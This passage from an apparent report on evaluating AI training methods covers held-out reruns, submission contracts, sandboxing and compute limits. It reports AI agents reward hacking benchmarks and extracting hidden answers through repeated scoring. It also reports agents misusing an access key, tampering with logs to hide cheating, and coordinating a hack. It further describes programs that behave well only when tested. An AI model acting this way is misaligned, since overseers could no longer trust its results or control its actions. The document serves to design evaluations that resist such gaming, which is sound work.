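It is hard to prove that a particular model uses this shortcut. The models trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash chose D in 65.91% and 72.64% of cases, which Liu and colleagues present as a warning sign. But D is usually correct, so a perfect model would choose it even more often. A more informative measure is accuracy calculated separately for each correct answer and then averaged, so that D counts no more than the other options. On this measure, the models scored only 45.15% and 48.90%. To show that the agents' training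 caused the imbalance, an evaluator would also need the base model's score.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts to measure how often agents use them. Seven agents built prediction programs for tables of artificial data and tried to get the best score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the same programs on a hidden set where the shortcut did not work.

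In one of the three tasks, each row of the table comes from a source, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict a number

y = β·x + b + noise.

Here x is a list of 50 measurements, β is a list of learnable weights, and b is an offset that differs between sources and cannot be inferred from the measurements. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up a source's past values instead of predicting new ones. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A program that knows β perfectly but not the offsets has a typical error of √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. Looking up past values can reduce this to nearly 0.5. Every source in the hidden set is new, so the lookup gives no advantage there.

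In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows, with the same target values. In the third, the labels are random, with two equally likely values, so no model can beat 50% accuracy without cheating, and the right response is to report that there is no pattern.

Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of any agent, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, which lowered its rate. In the runs where it did log some, the rate was 46.8%.

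In half the runs, the instructions included an explicit warning against such shortcuts, which lowered the average cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the warning. In a further experiment, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to assess the validity of each result as they recorded it, which made no difference. In most of their flagged runs, six of the seven agents showed that they had recognised the problem.

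It is debatable whether the agents cheated in the runs without a warning. A company that wants predictions about its existing customers should look up their past behaviour, and repeated sources are then useful information. A program that relies on such lookups is useless for new customers. Without the warning, the agents had been told only to improve the public score, not which of the two uses to prepare for. The runs with the warning are better evidence of misconduct, and the agents still used a shortcut in more than half of them.

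On the two tasks with numerical predictions, the median program that the judges had flagged had an error 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this does not independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show how much the score an agent could report overstated its program's performance.

### What a rerun catches

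An evaluator who suspects gaming can ask for the training program and run it again. Whether this helps depends on what the evaluator changes. If the program contains the 448 science questions and trains a model on them, a rerun with a new seed will give the same high score, because the questions are still in the program. A rerun on a different base model will probably give a high score too, since the new model can memorise the same questions. The improvement disappears only when the evaluator changes the task, so that the program has to prepare a model for questions its author has never seen.

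A script that contains the test questions will reproduce its results perfectly, so successful reproduction is no evidence against contamination. Rerunning the script exposes the cheating only if graders use a held-out input.

| Kind of gaming | Does a rerun on the same inputs catch it? | Does a rerun on held-out inputs catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | No, if the submitted code or data contain the test questions | Yes, if the task and its test questions are new |
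| Model substitution | Yes, if the submitted program does the stated training; no, if it fetches or copies a finished model | Yes, if the base model is new and the program cannot obtain a finished version of it |
| Picking a lucky seed | Yes, if the evaluator chooses new seeds | Yes, if the evaluator uses several seeds |
| Tuning to the grader | No | Only if the new task's grader doesn't have the same quirk |
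| Undeclared compute or human labour | Yes for work that the program has to repeat; no for work whose results it contains | Usually, because results prepared for the old task seldom help with a new one |

Detecting substitution and detecting contamination require different held-out inputs. The model Kimi K2.5 borrowed would probably have done well on a new task, because that model's developer had trained it to be generally useful. A new base model is a better check for substitution, but many public base models also have a public post-trained version, which a program with internet access could download instead. The evaluator therefore has to cut off the network or use a base model that nobody else has post-trained. The RE-Bench script would fail on any input that had no reference weights to copy.

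Picking a lucky seed is the easiest form of gaming to catch. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three runs will be about 1.7 points above the average, and the best of ten about 3.1. If the evaluator reruns the training with a few new seeds, this advantage disappears on average. The submitter gets the full advantage only by comparing models on the evaluator's questions, as agents could in PostTrainBench. Choosing with separate development questions is less reliable. In MMPostTrainBench, one agent's first two candidates both answered 62 of 137 development questions correctly. The agent submitted the second, which scored 0.94 points lower than the first on the final test.

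In July 2026, vineeth98, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, announced a contest to fine-tune a particular small model to 57% on a mathematics benchmark in the shortest time. Within three days, the record fell from 11 minutes 57 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds. The organiser repeats every record three times with new seeds on identical hardware, which protects the contest against lucky seeds and false reports of training time. Without held-out inputs, however, the reruns would not expose a program that trained on the test questions. They also cannot show whether a fast method works on another model, though that doesn't matter for a speed record on one fixed task.

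Undeclared work is harder to classify. Suppose a submitter spends a thousand hours searching for good settings, then hands in a program that trains for ten. If the settings also work on held-out inputs, the program is better and deserves its score. But the score is misleading as a measure of what the submitter can do in ten hours, which PostTrainBench aims to test. Rerunning the program cannot reveal the search, because the search is not part of it. The evaluator needs to supervise the development work or have records of it.

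### What survives a rerun on held-out inputs

A submitter who knows that the evaluator will run the program on new inputs can still try to game the result, for example by packing finished work into the program. A limit on submission size easily keeps out a whole model, since 4 billion weights take up about 8 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. However, fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model can produce files of a few megabytes. An answer key is even smaller. The 448 science questions have four options each, so the key needs only two bits per question, or 112 bytes in total, which no practical size limit would exclude.

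Packed answers help only with questions that the submitter has seen or guessed. Packed weights are a wider threat, because a generally capable model can do well on tasks its author did not foresee. If the program ignores the base model it receives and returns a stored one, the evaluator can often notice by comparing the weights before and after training. If the program instead adds stored changes to the base model, the result is harder to distinguish from real training. The evaluator can test for this by replacing the training data with useless data. If the model improves just as much, the improvement did not come from the data.

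A submitter can also guess the held-out inputs, because evaluators tend to choose from a small number of well-known base models and benchmarks. Suppose that a submitter has prepared for half of the plausible tasks and that preparation adds 20 points to the score on each. The expected average will then be 10 points too high, however many tasks the evaluator draws. Drawing more tasks does make the average more precise, and it makes the gaming easier to see because the scores will tend to fall into a high group and a low group. Evaluators can reduce the bias by writing new tasks or by using data that did not exist when the submitter handed in the program.

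Submitters can also learn about the inputs by submitting repeatedly. Each score the evaluator returns reveals a little about the inputs, so a submitter who makes enough attempts can adapt the program to them without ever seeing them directly. Prasad and colleagues list repeated querying among the main ways test information reaches a model. An evaluator can counter this by limiting attempts, reporting only rounded scores, or keeping some inputs for a single final test.

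New inputs may also share the flaws of the old ones. BaitBench's lookup programs would succeed again on a new table if they were retrained on it and its training and test rows again came from the same sources. A method that teaches a model to favour the most common answer will work on any multiple-choice test where one option is correct more often than the others. Running the procedure on new inputs shows only that a result carries over to inputs of that kind, so the evaluator must still check that the test measures the right thing.

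Finally, a submitter could write a program that behaves differently when it detects signs of an evaluation, such as an unfamiliar computer or an unusually short time limit. In an ordinary contest, the submitter has little reason to do this, because they want the program to perform as well as it can everywhere. But in a safety audit, a developer who finds a safety-training step expensive, or thinks it makes the model less useful, has an incentive to write a program that carries out the step for the auditor and skips it in normal use. Every rerun would then succeed, on both old and new inputs. To catch this, the auditor has to read the code, make the test conditions resemble normal use, or obtain evidence about the training run that produced the model in use.

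A model produced by a rerun may also detect that it is being tested. If every run produces a model that behaves well only during tests, the procedure will also get a high score.

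## Specifying the submission and choosing the held-out inputs

To rerun a procedure on held-out inputs, an evaluator needs a written contract stating what the submitter hands over and how the evaluator will run it. The evaluator also has to decide how different the held-out inputs will be from those the submitter develops with, because this determines which claim a good result can support. The evaluator should make both decisions before the submitter starts work, since a rule added after the first results will help some submitters and hurt others.

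### What the contract should fix

The specification should first define the program's inputs and outputs. A 2026 contest called WhestBench is a useful example. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, runs it with the contest platform AIcrowd. Each contestant writes a program that receives the weights of a small neural network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs, within a limit on computation. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the center eventually wants to predict a model's rare behaviour from its weights, because ordinary tests may not fool a highly intelligent system. WhestBench programs do not train anything, but the organisers run them on networks that contestants have not seen, so the contest needs much the same rules as an evaluation of training procedures.

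AIcrowd's *Estimator Contract* requires the program to contain a function that takes a network and a compute budget and returns a finite number for every neuron in every layer. A contract for a training procedure should be equally exact about the format of the base model, the number and format of the training examples, and the returned model. If the contract doesn't require the returned model to have the same size and design as the base model, a submitter could return a larger one.

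The evaluator should also supply the random seed. AIcrowd gives every contestant's program the same seed with each network, and may refuse a prize to a program that gets its random numbers any other way. In a training contest, this rule also prevents submitters from building a lucky seed into their code.

The evaluator also has to decide how to score a failed run. A WhestBench program that crashes, runs out of time or returns an invalid answer gets the score for an answer of all zeros. It also loses the discount for using less computation, so failing is always worse than deliberately returning zeros. Resetting a failed run to the base model's score doesn't guarantee that failing is worse, and two MMPostTrainBench runs gained from such a reset.

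The specification should list the pretrained weights, data and other outside material that the program may use. AIcrowd lets contestants include weights, lookup tables and precomputed results in a submission, but the grading machines have no network access. In AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), the organisers confirmed that contestants may train their estimators beforehand, and that this computation doesn't count because nobody can track it. For the contest's second phase, they reserved the right to reject any included file that they don't consider genuine data. A contract for a safety method also needs a rule on calls to other AI models, for example to write training examples, because the evaluator can't repeat the test if the program depends on a model that its owner has withdrawn.

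The contract also has to settle who chooses the hyperparameters. These are the settings that training does not learn, such as the step size η or the number of passes through the data. There are three common arrangements:

- The settings stay frozen. A good result then means that the method works out of the box, but a bad one may only mean that the old settings don't suit the new input.
- The program finds its own settings. A good result means that the method works without an expert.
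- A person retunes the settings for each input. A good result means that the method works in an expert's hands, and the expert's time is part of its cost.

AlgoPerf ranks algorithms that set their own hyperparameters separately from those that come with a range of values to search.

Finally, the evaluation needs a rule for what counts as a changed method. The simplest rule is that the code must stay identical except for the values in a declared list of settings. Each setting needs a permitted range, because some values can remove part of a method. For example, if a method adds a penalty for flattery to its training objective, setting the penalty's weight to zero produces a different method without changing the code.

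For a fine-tuning method meant to make chatbots flatter their users less, the contract might contain these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Input | A base model of 1 to 10 billion weights, 5,000 user requests without answers, and a seed |
| Output | A model of the same size and design |
| Outside material | Up to 10 megabytes of bundled files, no network and no calls to other models |
| Settings | The program chooses a step size between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and everything else stays fixed |
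| Failed run | The untreated model's score minus 10 points |
| Changed method | Any edit to the code counts as a new submission |

A limit of 10 billion weights would rule out a test on a larger model, so evaluators should check the terms against the inputs they plan to use.

### How far away the held-out inputs should be

| What is new | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
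| Data of the same kind | More conversations from the same source | The method did more than fit the examples its author saw |
| Dataset | Mathematics problems after development on conversations | The method works on another task with this model |
| Base model | A model of similar size from another developer | The method does not depend on the quirks of one model |
| Larger model | 70 billion weights after development on 4 billion | The method still works at that size |
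| Fault | Deception after development on flattery | The method treats more than one kind of fault |

A method that works on a new dataset may still fail on a new base model, and the reverse can happen too, so these distances have no single order. The held-out inputs should therefore match the claim. A laboratory that wants to use a method on its next model needs to see it work on other base models, preferably larger ones. It won't learn much about whether the method will transfer from more conversations from the same source.

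Changing one thing at a time helps, at least at first. If the dataset, the base model and the training software are all new and the method fails, the evaluator cannot tell which change was responsible. It also helps to run a baseline on every held-out input. New inputs may be harder or easier than the old ones, and the evaluator cannot distinguish a difference in difficulty from a weakness of the method using the raw score alone.

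*The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 contest that tested how well success on known datasets predicts success on new ones. Teams built programs that learn to outline organs and tumours on medical scans. They developed their methods on seven tasks, including the liver, the prostate and brain tumours. The organisers then released training scans for three "mystery" tasks: colon cancer, the spleen, and the blood vessels and tumours of the liver. Teams could retrain their programs on the new scans, but they could not change the method and could submit results only once.

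Grand Challenge, the platform that hosted the contest, allowed any technique as long as people did not set the parameters for individual tasks. *AutoML Segmentation for 3D Medical Image Data* (2020) describes one entry, in which every task-specific parameter had to come automatically from the dataset. A program can choose such parameters by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the data and checking the result on the rest.

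The main score was the Dice coefficient,

2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the region the program marked, B is the region a human expert marked, and the bars denote size. If both regions contain 100 points and share 71 of them, the score is 0.71. Of the 180 teams that registered, 31 completed the development phase and 19 the mystery phase. The table shows five of the 19.

| Team | Rank, known tasks | Rank, new tasks | Median Dice, known tasks | Median Dice, new tasks |
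|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| K.A.V.athlon | 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| NVDLMED | 3 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Lupin | 4 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| BCVuniandes | 12 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Across all 19 teams, the rank correlation between the two phases is about 0.85, so performance on seven tasks was a good guide to performance on three new ones. Antonelli and colleagues add that no team in the top eight moved by more than two places. This is true of the top eight in the mystery phase but not of the top eight in the development phase, because Lupin fell from fourth to tenth. An evaluator choosing a method after the development phase would not have known which of the leading teams would drop.

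The winner, nnU-Net, analyses the training scans for each task and configures its own image processing and network to suit them. In the next two years, it took part in 53 further segmentation tasks and won 33, sometimes with minor modifications. Getting such unusually strong evidence for a procedure required many inputs.

The contest's one serious weakness was that teams trained the models themselves and sent in finished outlines, because the organisers lacked the computing power to run everyone's programs. A team could therefore have changed its method for the new tasks or corrected outlines by hand. Antonelli and colleagues recommend that future organisers run the submitted programs themselves.

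The choice of inputs can also decide which method wins. In the first phase of WhestBench, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best programs mostly used variations of sampling (running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results). The organisers were more interested in methods that calculate the average from the weights. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which the organisers chose to make some of those methods more competitive. Both shapes are defensible choices, but results on either one don't support a claim about networks in general. All the networks also have random weights, so a good score does not show that a program would work on a trained network.

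### The weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) shows how much a result can depend on this distance. The researchers asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a chatbot with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a base model with 4 billion.

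The student had to learn to make yes-or-no judgements of three kinds: which of two chatbot replies people prefer, whether a mathematical solution is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the true answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and a worse one has a negative PGR. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. One extra point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR if the gap is 20 points, but 0.2 if it is 5.

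Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task in parallel for five days (800 hours in total) and reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents trained their own models and sent predictions to a remote scoring service, which returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues had removed the true answers from the agents' computing environments, and they allowed unlimited submissions. The agents found several kinds of shortcut across the three tasks:

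- They exploited patterns in the data. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In the coding task, an agent grouped the programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- They solved the task by another route. Agents wrote tests for the code and ran it, which revealed whether it worked without any help from the teacher or the student.
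- They exploited the scoring service. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true answer. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and agents found new ones after each repair. Anthropic disqualified the entries that it caught.

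The researchers had included an out-of-distribution test split, a set of questions from a different source or difficulty level than the training data. In mathematics and coding, some shortcuts that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on this split, because it changed the questions but kept the task. For example, a program that runs code to see whether it works can do so for hard problems as well as easy ones. Such a split is closer to new data of the same kind than to a new dataset.

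In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues therefore took two methods that agents had found on the chat task and reran them on mathematics and coding. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human-tuned baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

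These numbers are better evidence about the methods than the original 0.97, which was the best result from many submissions to a test the agents could use as often as they liked. They also show why the evaluator should use more than one held-out dataset, since both methods would have looked general if the only one had been mathematics.

### Why the rerun allowed retuning but no other changes

In these reruns, Wen and colleagues allowed new hyperparameters but did not let anyone add or remove components. If they had frozen the hyperparameters, a low score on coding could simply have meant that a step size suited to chat data was wrong for code.

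Allowing changes to the method would have undermined the test in the other direction. Someone who saw the second method fail on coding could have removed the component that relied on the student's prior ability. The new version might have scored well, but its score would have been evidence of that person's skill at repairing methods, and the original method would still have failed.

Retuning also needs limits, because each attempt gives the tuner another chance to pick a lucky result. The contract should state how many combinations of settings the tuner may try and which data may guide the choice. In the weak-to-strong problem, the student is supposed to learn without true answers, so using those answers to choose the settings lets them influence the training. It is safest to write the search into the program, as the Decathlon required, and let it use only the data that the contract supplies.

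Anthropic also tried a method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's own training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical post it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, where others reached 0.93 and 0.97. It was a different method from the one that had scored 0.94 and 0.47. The method tested on Sonnet 4 estimates how often the weak teacher errs on different kinds of examples and corrects its labels, using the larger model's preferences as a second opinion. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to help much.

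Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose. They may be right, but the trial changed the model, its size, the data and the training system at once, so it cannot show whether they are. It does show that a laboratory should not expect a method with a high PGR on a small model to help a large one without further work.

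They advise future studies to give agents several datasets and subject areas during development, then test the methods on entirely new ones. The Decathlon had already provided several development datasets through its seven known tasks. A submitter with only one development dataset can't easily tell whether a method is general or just suits that dataset.

### When the evaluator does the training

An evaluator can prevent some of these shortcuts by accepting only training data. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents four hours and one chip to choose useful examples from a large pool. The examples were records of an AI system using software tools or a command line. Each agent submitted five separate groups of equal size, ranked by how much it expected them to help. It could inspect the data and run the base model, but not train a model or see the test tasks.

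The evaluator then trained a fresh copy of the same 4-billion-weight model on each group with a fixed recipe. An agent therefore cannot submit a finished model or pick a training seed that happens to score well. It also cannot add test questions to the training data, because every example has to come from the pool, but the organisers still have to check the pool for contamination. Agents received no scores until they had made their final choices, so they could not use the scores to adjust them.

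The results were modest. In the tool-use task, all six agents' first choices beat a random selection, by an average of 0.35 to 1.78 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gain, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 1.83 points. In the command-line task, the ten agents ranged from 0.55 points below random selection to 0.99 above it. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified its best group in all three of its tool-use runs, but in only one of three command-line runs.

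A failed submission received the base model's score. Unlike in MMPostTrainBench, this was a real penalty, because even training on randomly selected data improved the model. In the command-line task, such training raised the score from the base model's 4.05% to 11.55%.

Like the DataPerf contest, DataSense-Bench tests the submitted data, not the method that produced it. The same agent often used different selection rules in different runs. In one tool-use run, Kimi K3 rejected examples that the base model found unusually easy or hard to predict. In the next it preferred examples of medium difficulty, and in the third it preferred easier ones. Zhang and colleagues collected a written description of each method but did not run the methods on new pools. To test a selection rule, an evaluator should ask for it as a program, apply it to another pool, and train a second base model on the result.

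This contract also makes the evaluator, rather than the submitter, responsible for training. The six agents in the tool-use task alone required 90 training runs.

The four contracts compare as follows.

| | What the evaluator receives | Who trains the models | What is new in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong study | Predictions, then methods to rerun | Agents, then the researchers | Two datasets, and in one trial a larger model and its training system |
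| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | Outlines on scans | Contestants | Three tasks |
| DataSense-Bench | Lists of training examples | Evaluator | Test questions |
| WhestBench | A program | Nobody during grading | Networks of the same kind |

### How repeated scoring uses up held-out inputs

An input stops being held out once a submitter can adapt to it, and seeing only the scores is enough to do that. As with lucky seeds, the best of several scores is too high even if the models are equally good. Suppose each model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, the test has 500 questions and the models' errors are independent. The best of ten scores will then be about 3.2 points too high on average, the best of 100 about 5.1 and the best of 1,000 about 6.6. Models from the same submitter usually make similar mistakes, which reduces these figures. But a submitter who uses each score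 to adjust the next submission can reach a higher score than one who only picks the best result.

A loose limit on submissions achieves little, since even reducing the limit from 1,000 to ten only halves the advantage. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed their agents' shortcuts only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same shortcuts.

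Other contests have set different limits on submissions. WhestBench reduced its limit from 50 submissions per team per day to ten. Decathlon allowed teams one submission a day in the development phase. Some teams opened extra accounts to get around this, and the organisers disqualified them after noticing that certain accounts had similar results. In a more recent imaging contest, HiLab's *Evaluate and Ranking* limits teams to one submission a week and five in total before the final test, for which they must submit a program.

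Coarse feedback also helps. The Decathlon's organisers showed teams only their average score over the seven development tasks, so a team couldn't see which task a change had helped. ARC Prize, which runs a contest on abstract puzzles, changed its score reporting in 2025 to reduce overfitting. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams that year, or about ten per team.

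Rounding is a simple form of coarse feedback. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, changing one answer moves the PGR by 0.005. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 will usually hide this change, which makes it harder to extract the true answers one by one. However, a submitter can alter other answers until the score is just below a rounding boundary, where one more correct answer changes the reported score. Rounding increases the number of submissions needed to extract each answer, so it works best with a strict limit on submissions.

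The strongest remedy is a final set of inputs that the evaluator uses once. Anthropic kept separate benchmarks for development and for held-out tests in its August 2026 study of safety-training methods. WhestBench is stricter and creates new inputs for the final test. During the first phase, the organisers scored each submission on 50 public networks and 50 private ones to watch for a gap between the two. A contestant pointed out on the forum that one submission used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which is hard to explain by chance. The program may have recognised the public networks and treated them differently. An evaluator who records the computation for each input can check for this pattern with almost no extra work.

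In AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organisers explained that such a program would gain nothing in the end, because only a final rerun decides the prizes. Each team may choose up to two submissions for the rerun, which uses new networks generated from an unused seed. The organisers set the number of new networks after seeing how close the leading programs are, so that they can tell those programs apart.

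WhestBench can do this easily because a computer can generate as many random networks as needed. Medical scans with expert outlines are expensive, and the Decathlon used up its mystery tasks in one contest. The organisers then opened a continuing competition in which teams could tune their methods on all ten tasks and submit 15 times. The median Dice score on the hardest target was 0.16 in the 2018 contest, while the lowest median for any target in the continuing competition was 0.47. Some of the improvement probably came from better methods, but we can't tell from these scores how much of it would carry over to an eleventh task.

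*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) reports that nnU-Net was also refined on all ten tasks before it took first place in the continuing competition. *Auto-nnU-Net* (2025) lists all ten datasets as publicly available for development. This is a good use of the data, but colon cancer, liver vessels and the spleen can no longer serve as held-out tasks for anyone. An evaluator who cannot generate new inputs should keep a few in reserve and use them only to test a method that someone is about to adopt.

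## Sandboxing the run and limiting its time and compute

Held-out inputs stay secret only if the program that trains on them cannot send them back to its author. An evaluator who reruns a submission is running someone else's code, so the run should take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, write and connect to.

A program that can read the test answers can train a model on them, and one that can change the scoring code can get a high score without training anything. A program that finds the evaluator's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can use forbidden services or attack other machines.

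A company that submits an unpublished training method also needs to know that its rivals can't read it, so each run should start on a clean machine, and the evaluator should delete or encrypt the code afterwards. Some contests avoid this problem by requiring every team to reveal its source code. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these, the 2020 edition of MineRL, in which teams wrote programs that learn to play the video game Minecraft.

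### Setting up the sandbox

The evaluator first builds a container, a package that holds the program and the exact version of every piece of software it needs. With the versions fixed, a library update after submission can't make the run fail or change its result. MLCommons, the organisation behind the AlgoPerf competition, recommends that participants also develop their programs in a container, so their set-up resembles the one used for scoring.

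Next, the evaluator copies the base model and the training data onto the machine and checks each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so the check catches damaged downloads and base models that someone has swapped for better ones. The program should be able to read these files but not alter them, or one run could affect the next.

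With the files in place, most programs can train without a network connection. Cutting the connection stops a program from downloading a finished model or sending out the held-out data. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, report that they ran all submissions in complete network isolation in case any contained malicious code. If a method has to contact another service, the evaluator can allow a short list of addresses and record every request. An approved address that accepts uploads is still a risk, because the program can use it to send data out.

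Isolation matters more when AI agents write or run the code. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation in separate sandboxes coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating past the scorer.

Training and scoring should run under separate accounts, preferably on separate machines, with the test answers only on the scoring side. The training account saves the finished weights, and the scoring account reads them. If one account does both jobs, a submitted program can look up the answers or leave a process running after training that changes the score.

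The two accounts should not share access keys either. Telling a program or agent not to misuse a key is weak protection, as PostTrainBench showed when an agent generated training data with a key meant only for scoring. If a run needs a key, the evaluator can create one that works for a single service, has a spending limit and expires when the run ends.

A size limit on submitted files makes it harder to hide a trained model in a submission. In the 2019 MineRL contest, the organisers automatically deleted every file larger than 4 megabytes. A 4-megabyte file can still hold 2 million weights at two bytes each, enough for a small game-playing network. Entrants can also easily evade a per-file limit by splitting a model into several files, so limiting the total size is safer.

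The evaluator should use a monitor outside the sandbox to record running time, memory use and attempted connections, because a program can falsify any log it can write to. Logs can also leak information to the submitter, whose program could, for example, print the held-out data as an "error message". The platform for the 2020 MineRL contest gave teams logs so that they could fix failed submissions, but withheld them for sensitive phases of the evaluation.

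Finally, the evaluator has to check the returned model. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so the scoring machine should accept only formats that store plain numbers. It can then check that the model has the agreed size and design, that no weights are missing or infinite, and that the weights differ from the base model's. Comparing the weights with those of well-known public models can expose model substitution. Comparing file hashes is not enough, since changing a single weight changes the hash.

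### Units for a limit

Reruns need a limit because a program that never finishes would occupy the evaluator's chips indefinitely. A limit also makes comparisons fairer, since many methods improve with longer training. The limit can be set in several units, and the choice of unit affects which methods do well.

| Unit | Methods it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Those with fast steps and efficient code | The result depends on the hardware and software |
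| Training steps | Those that do more work in each step | Submitters can redefine a step |
| Arithmetic operations | Those that need few operations, even if the chip performs them slowly | It ignores time spent moving data or waiting for it |
| Environment samples | Those that compute a lot per sample or learn from recordings | It leaves computation unlimited |

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and an environment sample is one moment of its interaction with a game or another environment.

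Suppose method A needs 50,000 training steps of 0.2 seconds each, and method B needs 40,000 steps of 0.3 seconds each. A takes 10,000 seconds and B takes 12,000. Only A would finish within a limit of 11,000 seconds, while only B would finish within a limit of 45,000 steps.

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, chose to measure training in AlgoPerf by wall-clock time. They argue that counting steps is meaningless when submitters can decide what a step includes, and that counting gradient calculations fails for the same reason. Neither count rewards a program for using a chip that would otherwise sit idle while it waits for data, or penalises one for using an impractical amount of memory.

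The disadvantage is that everyone's program has to run on the same hardware, with nothing else running on it. Dahl and colleagues suggest that assigning a standard weight to each basic operation might replace standard hardware, but they do not adopt this.

Submitters can also exploit how a run is timed. AlgoPerf stops the clock while it tests a partly trained model, so its rules forbid programs from computing during these pauses.

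Whatever the unit, submitters need to know the limit in advance. Many training programs gradually reduce their step size on a schedule planned to fit the total length of the run. Dahl and colleagues trained the same image classifier with the same algorithm for 186,666 steps and for 233,333. The median error was 22.7% for the shorter run and 22.6% for the longer one, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. An evaluator who compared the longer run with a rival tuned for speed would have given the rival a 20% advantage in step count unrelated to its method.

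A fixed limit can also be too low for some held-out inputs. A base model with ten times as many weights needs roughly ten times as much computation per training example. If the evaluator keeps a limit that suited a smaller model, a method may fail on the larger one only because it ran out of time.

### AlgoPerf's rules

There are two basic ways to compare training methods under a limit. The evaluator can stop every run after the same amount of time and compare the models, as PostTrainBench does after ten hours, or set a target and measure how long each method takes to reach it.

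AlgoPerf measures how long a training run takes to reach a target performance. Dahl and colleagues point out that the error curves of two runs often cross several times, so which run is ahead depends on when the evaluator stops. The evaluator also has to choose the target, but a target gives a precise meaning to the claim that one method is faster.

The first version had eight tasks, including image and speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. All timed runs used a machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips. To set each target, the organisers tried four standard training algorithms with 200 combinations of settings each. They reran the best combination with 20 seeds and used the median result as the target, so that one lucky run could not make it unreachable. These runs had only three quarters of the time participants would get.

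The two tuning rules represent different users. Under the external tuning rule, a submitter supplies a range of settings. The organisers try several on each task and count only the fastest run, as a user with several machines might do. Under the self-tuning rule, the program gets a single run, and any search for better settings counts towards its time.

For each task, let r be a program's time divided by the fastest competitor's time. AlgoPerf's score is equivalent to giving the program

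(4 − r)/3

points for the task and averaging over all tasks. The fastest program earns 1 point and one that takes twice as long earns 0.67. A program that takes more than four times as long, or misses the target, earns nothing.

The held-out variants are there because small changes to a network can reverse a ranking of training algorithms. In one of Dahl and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm called Nesterov trained an image classifier to an error of 3.8%, compared with 4.1% for the popular AdamW. The researchers then changed how finely the last part of the network scans the image. Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's hardly changed. Starting Nesterov with smaller steps brought its error back down, so the problem was in the settings, and a user with a slightly different network could easily have run into it.

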